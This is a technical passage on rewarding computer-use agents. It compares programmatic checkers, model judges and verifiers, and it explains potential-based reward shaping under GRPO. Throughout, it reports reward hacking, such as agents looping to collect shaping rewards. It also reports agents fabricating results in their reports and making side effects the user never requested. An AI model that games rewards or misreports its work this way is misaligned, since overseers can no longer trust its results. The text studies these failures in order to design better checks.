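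Later systems automate more of the work. *UltraCUA* combines existing checks and has a model invent a task that would satisfy the combination. For example, checks for a file and a web address might become a task to find a page and download a document from it. This method produced over 4,000 of its tasks. It guarantees that each task has a check, but it can't produce tasks that need other kinds of checks. *EvoCUA* (2026) instead has a model write the instruction and its checker together and revise them in response to feedback.

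*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reuses much of its checking code across tasks in the same application. For each of 33 desktop applications, a model wrote a library of functions, about 18 on average, that read the application's state. The system then generated 1,000 tasks, each with about seven checks built on these functions, and added new functions where a task needed them.

To find errors in a library, Wei and colleagues ran a strong agent on about 15 fairly easy tasks per application. For each requirement, they compared the checker's verdict with that of a model that had examined the attempt. When the two verdicts differed and the checker seemed to be wrong, the system repaired the checker. It could not change the goal or the recorded attempt to remove the disagreement. The finished checkers agreed with human verdicts more closely than a model judge did, especially when success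 depended on details that screenshots don't show. Because the repairs relied on the model's verdicts, an error that the model and the checker shared would have survived.

The broadest test so far of checkers written by models is less encouraging. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks, then tested the checkers on 4,993 hidden solutions, both valid and invalid. The tasks involve calling tools, changing an application's state and editing code, not operating a GUI. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, wrote checkers that rejected 94.6% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the valid ones. All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. On the application-state tasks, which are the closest to GUI work, the checkers accepted 27.7% of valid solutions on average across the 19 models.

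In one failure, on a banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker that allowed only listed operations, but it left a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes off the list. All nine valid solutions included that lookup, so the checker rejected them all. The model's own test solution also left out the lookup, and the model submitted the checker without seeing a correct solution pass.

Between 88% and 96% of the false negatives that Yin and colleagues analyzed, depending on the model, came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. A developer can easily catch such a checker by running it on one solution known to be correct, which *UI-Mate*'s reference end state provides. The models in *VerifierBench* had no such solution. A checker that accepts only one route can still pass this test, so *WorkRover* also tests its checkers on valid alternatives obtained independently. It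 then gives each checker one final test and discards any that fail rather than repairing them.

*Veritas* (2026) addresses the harder version of the problem, in which the model is given only the task and the starting state, without a reference solution or any attempts to learn from. Its checkers can return "no verdict" as well as pass or fail. In training, a developer could drop attempts that get no verdict instead of guessing whether to reward or punish them.

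## What accuracy is lost when a model, not a program, judges success?

Someone has to write a checker for each new kind of task, so developers who want to train on thousands of tasks often use a judge instead. A judge is a general model prompted to decide from the trajectory whether the agent completed the task. It can score almost any task a user can describe in words. The lost accuracy is mostly due to false positives. Judges tend to accept more failed attempts than checkers do, although they may reject fewer successful ones. Newer judges accept far fewer failures but need more computation for each verdict.

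### Rules, learned rewards and judges

Hu and colleagues arrange GUI rewards in a three-tier pyramid to show the trade-off between accuracy and generality. Checkers and other rules are at the base, learned rewards are in the middle, and judges are at the top.

Some of the survey's examples don't fit these tiers. GUI-G² rewards a click according to a bell curve centered on the correct button. The survey lists it under rules, and also under learned rewards because the curve is wider for larger buttons. But a fixed formula sets that width from the button's size, so nothing is learned from data. WebRL trains a reward model, but the survey lists it under judges.

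It is more useful to compare rewards by the evidence they use and by what someone must supply for each new task. The checker for order 1042 reads the database, but a designer has to write the test and the list of allowed changes. A judge needs only the instruction for each new task, but its evidence is limited to what appeared on the screen. GUI-G² needs the location of the right button on every screen it scores.

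### From one screenshot to many

*DigiRL* (2024) trained a phone agent with a judge that could read images. The agent completed 68.2% of the test tasks, compared with 17.7% for the best earlier agents. Cui and colleagues report that the judge received only the instruction and the final screenshot. These are enough to tell whether an agent opened the right settings page, but not whether it saved the new address on order 1042.

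WebRL, also from 2024, used an outcome reward model, a model trained to predict whether a whole attempt succeeded. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes it as a response to the scarcity of feedback on the web. Hu and colleagues add that WebRL trained the reward model on attempts by the current agent, so that the training data reflected the agent's changing behavior.

Other judges receive more screenshots. The judge in WebVoyager, a web benchmark, gets up to 30 by default, along with the agent's final answer but not its list of actions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses in this design. The agent may make up its answer, and the judge can miss the one screenshot that matters in a long series.

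*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebJudge, which addresses both. It extracts the key requirements from the instruction, scores each screenshot for relevance, and decides whether the attempt succeeded from the most relevant screenshots and the full list of actions. In one comparison, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts, while WebVoyager's judge agreed with them on 78.7%.

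*ZeroGUI* (Hu et al., 2025) used models to generate both the training tasks and the rewards. Its judge sees the screenshots but none of the agent's text, so the agent's claims can't mislead it. ZeroGUI queries the judge several times and counts an attempt as a success only if every answer is yes. If the answers were independent, three queries would cut a 30% false positive rate to 2.7%, but would also cut a 90% acceptance rate for real successes to 73%. Repeated answers from one model about the same screenshots tend to share errors, so both effects are probably smaller in practice. Training with ZeroGUI raised two agents' scores by 63% and 14% in relative terms.

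Model judges are still used for training. *OpenWebRL* (2026) gives a web agent a positive reward only if its responses follow the required format and GPT-4.1 judges the attempt a success. To save money, the team also trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on GPT-4.1's verdicts for 12,500 attempts. This smaller judge is likely to copy some of GPT-4.1's mistakes.

### What experts found

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 attempts by four web agents on five benchmarks. Experts labeled each attempt for success, side effects and repetitive loops. The study then compared 12 judges with those labels, measuring precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded. Recall is the share of real successes that a judge accepts, or 1 minus the false negative rate.

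| Source of the verdict | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own checkers | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, given the final accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the final accessibility tree | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, given the final accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |

The most precise model judge accepted more failed attempts than the checker programs did, but it missed fewer successful ones. No judge reached 70% precision, and about 30% of the attempts that the most precise one accepted had failed, against 16% for the checkers. That judge missed 17% of the successes, while the checkers missed 44%.

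More evidence didn't always help, and GPT-4o mini did slightly worse overall with a screenshot and the accessibility tree than with the tree alone. It was especially poor at detecting side effects. With the tree alone, only 7% of its side-effect warnings matched the experts' labels, so withholding the reward after each warning would reject many good attempts.

These judges are well behind today's models, so the figures are better evidence of the kind of errors judges make than of the current error rate. Rosset and colleagues also disputed some of the expert labels. They re-examined 30 attempts that the experts had labeled successful and considered 8 of them failures. In one, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened an item with a phone screenshot.

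### The Universal Verifier, step by step

In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues published a judge called the Universal Verifier, which breaks the verdict into smaller decisions. For order 1042 it would work roughly as follows.

1. **Write a rubric.** A model turns the instruction into separate criteria, each worth some points. It might give 2 points for finding the right order, 4 for entering the new address and 3 for saving it. The model doesn't get the trajectory at this stage, so it can't adapt the criteria to what the agent happened to do.
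2. **Choose screenshots for each criterion.** A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and the verifier keeps the best few for each. The screen with the search result would count toward finding the order, and the last screen toward saving the address.
3. **Score the rubric twice.** The verifier first scores the attempt from the agent's recorded actions and claims, then again with the chosen screenshots, which override the claims. A difference between the scores can expose an invented claim. In one attempt, an agent reported a 6.2% improvement from a research paper whose abstract gave 2.8%.
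4. **Look for side effects.** A separate check looks for lasting changes that the user didn't request. In one case, a user asked only for a comparison of shipping costs, and the agent put the product in the shopping cart.
5. **Decide the outcome.** The verifier gives a yes or no answer to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. It also records where and how the attempt went wrong.

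The rubric produces a process score:

r_proc = points earned / points available

The verifier scores only the criteria that apply. If a user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, the verifier leaves out the criterion for ordinary blueberries when organic ones are in stock. A mistake on one criterion also doesn't reduce the points for others. An agent that types the wrong address into order 1042 and saves it loses the 4 points for the address but keeps the other 5. Its process score is therefore 0.56, though the outcome is still a failure.

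The process score and the outcome can differ for reasons outside the agent's control. If the shop's website goes down before the agent can save the customer's new address, and the agent reports this, the process score can be 1 while the outcome is a failure. A terminal reward must be based on the outcome, because the parcel will still go to the old address.

Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement during development to better rubrics. Earlier rubrics often contained requirements the user had never stated. In one task, the agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by the concert's performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket information and links, so the agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Under the revised rubric, it earned 5 of 6 and passed.

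### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a set of attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labeled 140 of the attempts, and annotators from Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, labeled another 106. The table gives false positive and false negative rates for the outcome.

| Judge | Base model | False positives, in-house | False negatives, in-house | False positives, Browserbase | False negatives, Browserbase |
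|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier almost never accepted a failed attempt in the in-house set, but it rejected about a third of the successes. Its agreement with the in-house labels was 0.64 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The original WebVoyager judge scored 0.31 and the original WebJudge 0.44.

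Rosset and colleagues also ran the two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on GPT-5.2, the Universal Verifier's base model. On the in-house set, both became much stricter, accepting fewer failures but also rejecting more successes. As a result, κ rose only to 0.43 for WebVoyager and fell to 0.33 for WebJudge. The researchers conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design.

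The base model matters a great deal for false positives, even if it matters less for overall agreement. Switching the WebVoyager judge to GPT-5.2 removed most of its false positives without any change to its design. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier had a false positive rate of 0.36, not much better than the WebVoyager judge's 0.45 with the same model. The Universal Verifier's near-zero rate required both its design and the stronger model.

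The in-house results may overstate the verifier's accuracy, because the team spent 32 rounds of development improving it on that set. The Browserbase results may too, because the annotators finalized their labels only after reading the verifier's verdict and reasoning. Measured against the labels they gave beforehand, the verifier's false negative rate was 0.62, not the 0.31 in the table. Of the 34 outcome labels that the annotators changed, 31 went from success to failure. Some changes were clearly corrections. For example, one annotator had accepted an attempt to find the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions, then noticed a cheaper one in the results. In other cases, the annotators may simply have deferred to a confident explanation.

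People also disagree about these attempts. Agreement between two Browserbase annotators (κ) was 0.53 to 0.57, about the same as the 0.58 between the verifier and the final labels. It would be hard to show that any verifier does much better on such labels.

### Why false positives matter most when success is rare

If an agent makes 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed, the in-house error rates imply that the original WebVoyager judge would accept 76 of the successes and 405 of the 900 failures. Only 16% of the attempts it rewards would be real successes. The Universal Verifier would accept 68 successes and 9 failures, which raises that share to 88%.

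The second figure is uncertain because the in-house set had only about 59 failed attempts, judging from the reported rates. A false positive rate of 0.01 on that set means at most one mistake, and a verifier that wrongly accepts 5% of failures would get such a result about one time in five. If the true rate were 5%, the share of rewards that were deserved would fall from 88% to 60%. At the Browserbase rates, it would be 49%.

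False positives can also give different rewards to attempts that all failed, which leads GRPO to reinforce some failures over others. If all eight attempts in a group fail, the original WebVoyager judge would still accept some and reject others 99% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. With a false positive rate of 1%, this would happen in about 8% of such groups. Random errors make learning noisier but tend to cancel out over many updates, whereas errors that consistently favor one kind of behavior can teach the agent to produce it.

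The choice of judge also changes how capable an agent appears. On 593 WebVoyager tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 had a success rate of 90.6% according to the benchmark's own judge, but 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier.

### Verifiers that inspect the software

Even if a verifier reads the screenshots perfectly, it can't detect what never appeared on the screen, so some verifiers operate the software themselves after the agent has finished. For order 1042, such a verifier could reopen the order page and read the address. If the site had displayed "saved" without saving the change, the verifier would see the old address.

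*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the job of judging success between two models. A general model, called the reasoner, turns the user's task into a search for evidence. If the user asked for two photos, for example, the reasoner asks for the newest photos in the gallery. A GUI agent then carries out that search. It summarizes what it found and what the original agent did as short claims, and the reasoner checks whether the two sets are consistent.

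This works partly because checking a task is easier than doing it. On AndroidWorld, the same agent completed 66.7% of the searches in an average of 6.2 steps, but only 53.6% of the original tasks, in an average of 14.7 steps. ProRe averaged 93.7% accuracy on more than 3,000 phone attempts. Even at that accuracy, rewards can be unreliable for a weak agent. If a verifier is right 93.7% of the time on both successes and failures, and 10% of attempts succeed, only 62% of the attempts it accepts are real successes.

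ProRe searches the software each time it judges an attempt, even when the screenshots already show whether the agent succeeded. Cui and colleagues designed a verifier called VAGEN to avoid this. It starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, with the agent's reasoning removed by a model. If these aren't enough, it retrieves earlier screenshots. If it still can't decide, it runs commands or operates the software.

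They compared it with other designs on OSWorld-Verified, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the base model for all. They used human-corrected labels because the benchmark's checkers reject some successes.

| Verifier | Evidence | Accuracy on a strong agent | Precision on a weak agent | Recall on a weak agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Final screenshot | 73.8% | 68.4% | 52.9% |
| WebRL | Final screenshot and all actions | 79.8% | 76.6% | 56.2% |
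| ZeroGUI | Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 76.6% | 79.4% |
| ProRe | Attempt and live software | 87.3% | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| VAGEN | Attempt, and live software if needed | 92.9% | 88.5% | 90.1% |

The strong agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, so the verifier may share some of its blind spots. The weak agent was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which completed 22.4% of the tasks. Cui and colleagues also trained UI-TARS on 6,000 synthetic tasks with rewards from each verifier, keeping the tasks and training method the same. Its success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose to 34.3% with VAGEN and about 30.5% with ProRe, so the more accurate rewards produced a better agent.

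### Learning what to check

VAGEN relies on an expensive general model. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small judge to choose which checks to run and decide when it has enough evidence. A separate GUI agent, which they did not train, runs the checks. One task required notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict, while VeriCUA's judge looked for any slide without notes and stopped when it found one.

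The judge can't practice several times on the same finished attempt, because inspecting the software may change it and repeating the agent's actions may not recreate it. VeriCUA therefore compares rewards across different attempts:

| Verdict | Without inspecting the software | After inspecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |

An unresolved verdict gets −1. If the judge would be right with probability q when answering at once, its expected reward for doing so is q − 0.7(1 − q), or 1.7q − 0.7. If inspecting the software would make it certain, the expected reward for inspecting is 0.7. Inspecting therefore has the higher expected reward only when q is below about 0.82. Above that, the schedule favors answering at once, which saves computation but allows some mistakes that inspection would have prevented.

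VeriCUA's 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with checkers on 82.0% of desktop attempts, 77.5% of phone attempts and 62.8% of web attempts. Its average was 74.1%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.4 with examples in its prompt. The agent that carried out the checks also used roughly half as many tokens.

Wang and colleagues argue that strategy matters more than model size, since the untrained 4-billion-parameter judge and GPT-5.4 had similar averages. But GPT-5.4 was about 8 points better on the desktop and about 10 points worse on phones. The trained judge, which is far cheaper to run, only matched GPT-5.4 on the desktop. Agreement on the web was 62.8%, which is weak for a yes-or-no question.

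Better verdicts produced a modest gain in training. Out of 280 tasks, the initial agent solved 123 at least once in four attempts. It solved 127 after training with ZeroGUI's judge, 128 with the untrained VeriCUA judge and 132 with the trained VeriCUA judge. Chance could account for much of these differences.

### Giving the judge a finished example

*GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing evidence before training starts. For each task, it saves a screenshot from a successful attempt, and a model draws boxes around the parts that show success. For order 1042, this could be the order page with the new address marked. The judge then compares each new attempt with this screenshot, called a goal-state anchor, and also receives the list of actions.

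GSAR was 91.5% accurate on phone attempts, averaged over four judge models, compared with 68.3% for DigiRL's method. Most of the gain comes from the picture. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, accuracy was 64.4% without the picture, 87.3% with the unmarked picture and 90.2% with the boxes added.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent on 42 AndroidWorld tasks and tested it on the full benchmark. Its success rate rose from 26.7% to 30.2% with GSAR and to 32.8% with the benchmark's checkers, a difference of three tasks out of 116. Each training step took about 2,340 seconds with GSAR and 2,750 with the checkers. This comparison favors GSAR because the experiment ran the checkers after every action, and each check had to query the phone.

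GSAR gives up some generality in return. Each task needs a successful example, and a person has to provide one if no model can complete the task. A single picture also shows only one valid result, so the judge may reject others, as a narrow checker would. A picture also works poorly for tasks such as deletion, where success means that something is no longer on the screen.

### Is the trade-off smaller, or just paid for in computation?

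A general verifier replaces the work of writing a check for every task with development work done once, plus computation for every attempt. An expert took three weeks to develop the Universal Verifier, which typically makes about 65 model calls to judge a 47-screenshot attempt. At that rate, judging eight attempts at each of 17,000 tasks, the size of the UltraCUA collection, would take nearly 9 million calls. Writing that many checkers by hand at OSWorld's rate would take one person about 40 years.

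Examining more screenshots doesn't always make a judge more accurate. VAGEN used an average of 12 per verdict, compared with 14 for ZeroGUI and 24 for ProRe, and was more accurate than both. But it also took about 17 steps in the software to judge attempts that averaged 28 steps. This slows training when each step has to wait for live software, and the software has to stay available after the agent has finished.

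A model verifier can't obtain every kind of evidence, however much computation it uses. It can reopen order 1042, but it can't practically open every other order to see whether the agent changed one by mistake. A checker with database access can check them all in one comparison. On someone else's website, both may be unable to tell whether the agent's actions triggered an email to the customer.

A judge that is accurate on one kind of software may also be less accurate on another. In Cui and colleagues' tests, ProRe agreed with the benchmark's checkers on 91.4% of Claude's phone attempts but only 80.2% of its desktop attempts. VeriCUA, trained on desktop tasks, scored almost 20 points lower on web tasks. A judge will return a verdict on nearly any task, so it is easy to overstate how many kinds of task it can judge reliably. Testing where its verdicts are reliable still requires checkers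 or human labels, and VeriCUA also needed checkers for its 280 training tasks.

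## When does adding a dense reward leave the goal unchanged?

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for saving the new address on order 1042, and a designer adds 0.1 each time it opens the edit form, to guide it. A competent agent opens the form on step 7, saves on step 12 and earns 1.1. Another agent opens the form on step 7, clicks Cancel, opens it again on step 9 and keeps repeating this. With a limit of 50 steps, the second agent opens the form 22 times and earns 2.2 without ever changing the address. With no step limit and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the discounted return is about 4.7 for looping forever and about 1.0 for saving.

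Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had the same problem with a simulated bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They rewarded the agent for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It learned to circle its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 meters, collecting the reward on each lap.

A designer could stop the loop by rewarding only the first opening. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which attempts the agent prefers. To be sure of leaving the goal unchanged, a dense reward has to subtract what it gave for progress when the agent loses that progress.

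### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what form such a reward must take. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that says how close the state is to the goal. When an action a takes the agent from s to s′, the dense reward is:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ must be the discount factor used in the agent's return. If γ = 1, the dense reward is the change in potential.

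According to their theorem, a policy is optimal with F added if and only if it is optimal without it. Klassen (2016) adds in lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the same holds for near-optimal policies, because F lowers the value of every policy from state s by exactly Φ(s). The theorem holds even if Φ is a poor measure of progress.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if a dense reward doesn't have this form, adding it changes the optimal policy in some environment with some original reward. It may still be harmless on a particular task, but knowing that requires examining the task.

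### Why the payments cancel

The proof is a short sum. Take an attempt with three steps, from s₀ to s₃, and add up the discounted dense rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. For an attempt of N steps, the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent's actions affect which state an attempt ends in, but not the starting potential, Φ(s₀). The designer therefore has to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends. Shaping then adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to the return of every attempt from a given start, so the attempts keep their original ranking.

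Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives this proof for attempts of finite length and an example of what happens when the final potential isn't set to zero. One ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Entering the first gives the agent 100 + 10γ, and entering the second gives it 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The final potential must also be zero when a step limit ends the attempt, although the same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it.

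Forgetting to set the final potential to zero matters less when discounting is heavy. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) studies a navigation task with a limit of 324 steps and a γ of 0.99, where the leftover term at the time limit can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most 8% of the largest potential. GUI attempts are usually too short for discounting to help, since with the same γ, γᴺ is still 0.61 after 50 steps.

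### Order 1042 with potentials

Let Φ be 0 at the start, 0.25 when the order page is open, 0.5 when the edit form is open and 0.75 when the form contains the new address. The attempt ends when the agent clicks Save or gives up, and the final potential is 0. With γ = 1, a successful attempt earns:

| Event | Dense reward | Terminal reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order page opens | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
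| Edit form opens | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Agent types the address | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Agent saves and the attempt ends | −0.75 | +1 | +0.25 |
| Whole attempt | 0 | +1 | +1 |

Opening the form still adds 0.25, but clicking Cancel now subtracts 0.25, so the loop gives no net reward. An agent that types the address, cancels and gives up ends with a total of 0, as it would with the terminal reward alone. It gains 0.75 by the time it has typed the address, loses 0.5 by returning to the order page and loses the last 0.25 by stopping there.

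With γ = 0.99, each trip around the loop subtracts about 0.005 from the agent's reward. The agent recovers this afterward because the remaining penalties are delayed by two steps and so count for less.

### Where the help comes from

If the totals are unchanged, shaping can only help by giving the agent information sooner. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) makes this precise for Q-learning. A Q-learning agent estimates the return that will follow each action in each state, and corrects this estimate, called a Q-value, after every step. The paper proves that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same corrections as an agent that lacks those rewards but starts with Q-values higher by Φ(s).

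Suppose the agent clicks Cancel in the edit form for the first time, with γ = 1. If it has shaping and its Q-values start at zero, it receives −0.25 and lowers its estimate for that click in proportion. If it has no shaping but its Q-values start at 0.5 in the edit form and 0.25 on the order page, the drop from 0.5 to 0.25 gives the same error of −0.25. These starting values are the same for every action in a state, so they don't affect the choice between actions under the usual selection rules.

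A potential is therefore an initial guess at each state's value, which the agent corrects through experience. The ideal guess is the return an optimal policy would get from that state. A bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora warns that if Q-values start too low, the time an agent needs to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

Two potentials with the same optimal policy can also lead to different behavior early in training. In the navigation study, the potential is negative far from the goal and rises toward zero as the agent gets closer. Falling into lava ends the attempt, which raises the potential to zero and gives the agent an immediate bonus. The total bonus is the same as for reaching the goal, so lava is never the best choice, but *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* predicts more deaths while the policy is still close to random.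 The order-1042 task would have the same problem if its potentials ran from −1 to −0.25, because giving up on the first step would earn +1 immediately.

### An early use on web forms

*Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) uses potentials to train a web agent with deep Q-learning. The potential is the share of relevant page elements that match the correctly completed form. On a flight-booking form with three fields, entering the right date gives a reward of about a third of a point, and opening the date picker without choosing a date gives no reward.

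The form allowed more than 14 million different instructions. With a terminal reward of +1 or −1 and a penalty of 0.1 per step, the agent learned to click the submit button immediately, which kept the penalties low. The agent also never succeeded with the dense reward alone, because it couldn't match the words in the instruction to the elements on the page. Once Gur and colleagues added features that compared the words directly, the agent with the dense reward solved the task completely. Training on easier versions of the form, with the same features, brought success above 90%.

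Their formula was γ(Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), which differs slightly from the theorem's. If γ is 0.99, filling in a field and clearing it again would add about 0.003 to the return. The two steps also incur 0.2 in penalties, so the error was harmless here. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) later used a similar reward, giving 1/N for each correct field on a form with N fields.

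### Learned potentials, hidden state and history

Gur and colleagues knew what the finished form should look like. On most GUI tasks, a model has to estimate progress, and developers may keep training it while the agent learns. This breaks the original theorem's assumption that each state has one fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that the guarantee survives if the formula uses each state's potential at the time of the visit:

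F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times when the agent arrived in s and s′. The same terms cancel, even if the potentials are random numbers that never converge. Wiewiora's equivalence fails, however, because an initial Q-value can't reflect later changes in the potentials.

In practice, the training program has to store each score and reuse it. Suppose a model scores the edit form at 0.5 when the agent arrives, but scores it again at 0.4 when the agent leaves. Opening the form adds 0.25 to the reward and cancelling subtracts only 0.15, so the agent gains 0.1 from every loop, as with the faulty reward at the start.

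A consistent score used as a potential leaves the goal unchanged even if the score is wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to learn a potential from a model's judgments and improve it throughout training. The guarantee doesn't require true potentials, although fast learning may. This makes one common reason for abandoning exact shaping look weak, namely that it is rarely tractable when the true potentials are unknown. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) give that reason in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* for departing from exact shaping in MiRA, their web-agent training method.

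The guarantee also assumes that the policy can see the whole state. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* extends it to agents with a limited view, because the shaping rewards cancel within every attempt, whatever the agent saw. A designer with access to the shop's database can compute Φ from data the agent never sees. A designer without access can compute Φ from the screenshots or from an estimate of the hidden state, as Eck, Soh and colleagues do for planning in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*. This keeps the guarantee but makes the guidance worse, because the screenshots leave out part of the state.

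Progress can also depend on what happened earlier. If the user asks the agent to compare two orders, the second order's page looks the same whether or not the agent has read the first, so a potential that counts the orders read so far can't be computed from the current screen alone. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) allows potentials that depend on the whole history, provided they are bounded, the discount factors match and the final potential is zero. Designers can equivalently include the history in the state.

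The guarantee fails if the agent can influence the starting potential, Φ(s₀). This can happen when Φ scores something the agent writes, such as a prediction, because Φ(s₀) then varies between attempts.

### Why exact shaping does nothing for GRPO

All the attempts in a GRPO group start from the same state, so exact shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to every reward and to the group's mean. The constant cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, and the standard deviation doesn't change. In the order-1042 group with one success and three failures, the advantages remain +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If all four attempts fail, their rewards are still equal, so the agent learns nothing from them.

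Shaping helps a Q-learning agent by rewarding it sooner, but the simplest form of GRPO ignores when rewards arrive. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes this to the method's assumption that the only reward comes at the end.

A small mistake can make shaping worse than useless. GRPO normally adds up rewards without discounting, so the formula for F must use γ = 1. If a designer leaves γ at 0.99, the agent loses 1% of the current potential at every step before the last. Take four failed attempts at order 1042:

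| Where the attempt went | Total dense reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Typed the address, then cancelled | −0.03 | −1.73 |
| Stopped at the order page | −0.0025 | +0.44 |
| Never found the order | 0 | +0.64 |
| Never found the order | 0 | +0.64 |

The penalties are tiny, but they are the only difference between the attempts in the group, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference. Training would push the agent away from the attempt that came closest to succeeding.

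### Crediting steps separately

Designers can keep the timing of rewards by giving each step its own advantage. Older work on simulated robots did this with PPO and similar methods, and dense rewards helped a great deal. In *GRIDTOPIX*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2021) had two agents carry furniture through a room. The agents succeeded 58% of the time with a reward for each change in the distance to the goal, and 1% of the time without it. This reward only approximates exact shaping, because the distance isn't zero when an attempt runs out of time.

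Crediting each step separately doesn't help if the training method counts all rewards to the end of the attempt. With exact shaping, the dense rewards from any state s onward add up to −Φ(s), whatever the agent does next. *TAPO* (2026) describes GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that compares steps from different attempts that reached the same screen. If it compares full future rewards, −Φ(s) is the same for every step in the group and cancels again. PPO avoids this because it gives more weight to rewards in the next few steps and relies on its critic for the rest. The critic is imperfect, particularly early in training, so an immediate reward can still teach the agent something.

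*PGPO* (2026) uses potentials to assign credit instead of adding them to the reward. It estimates a state's potential from the attempts in the group that passed through it, and turns the change in potential at each step into an advantage. A simple estimate would be the share of those attempts that succeeded. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at order 1042. It succeeds in one, types the address but cancels in another, and never opens the form in the other two. The edit form and the typed address then each have a potential of 0.5, and the saved address has a potential of 1. Clicking Save gets an advantage of +0.5, while typing the address gets 0 because the agent did it in both attempts that reached the form. With this estimate, a group without a success would give no signal, because every potential would be zero.

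Step-level rewards can also cause serious problems when GRPO normalizes them. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, rewarded language-model agents for predicting what they would observe next. The dense reward was 0.1 times the change in the prediction score, so it could never shift an attempt's total by more than 0.1. But the training program normalized the rewards of individual steps, up to 200 from a group of four attempts. When all four attempts failed, these small changes accounted for most of the differences between steps, and dividing by the standard deviation turned them into large advantages.

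All eleven runs that kept this reward and the standard normalization collapsed. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of training without the dense reward, but no higher. The theorem didn't cover this reward, because the agent's own predictions determined both the starting and the final potential. The experiment is still a warning for designers whose potentials satisfy the theorem, because limiting the total dense reward does little to limit the size of the normalized steps.

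### Keeping the final potential

The other way to get a signal from GRPO is to break the rule about the final potential on purpose. If γ = 1, the starting potential is zero and the designer leaves the final one in place, an attempt earns:

R = 1[task completed] + λΦ(s_N)

Failed attempts that end at different distances from the goal now get different rewards, so GRPO can rank them. *TEV* departs from the theorem in this way for that reason. Only the last potential remains in the total, so a designer who gives the whole attempt one advantage doesn't need to compute the others, and the dense reward becomes partial credit at the end. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses this shortcut to reward written reasoning without scoring each intermediate sentence.

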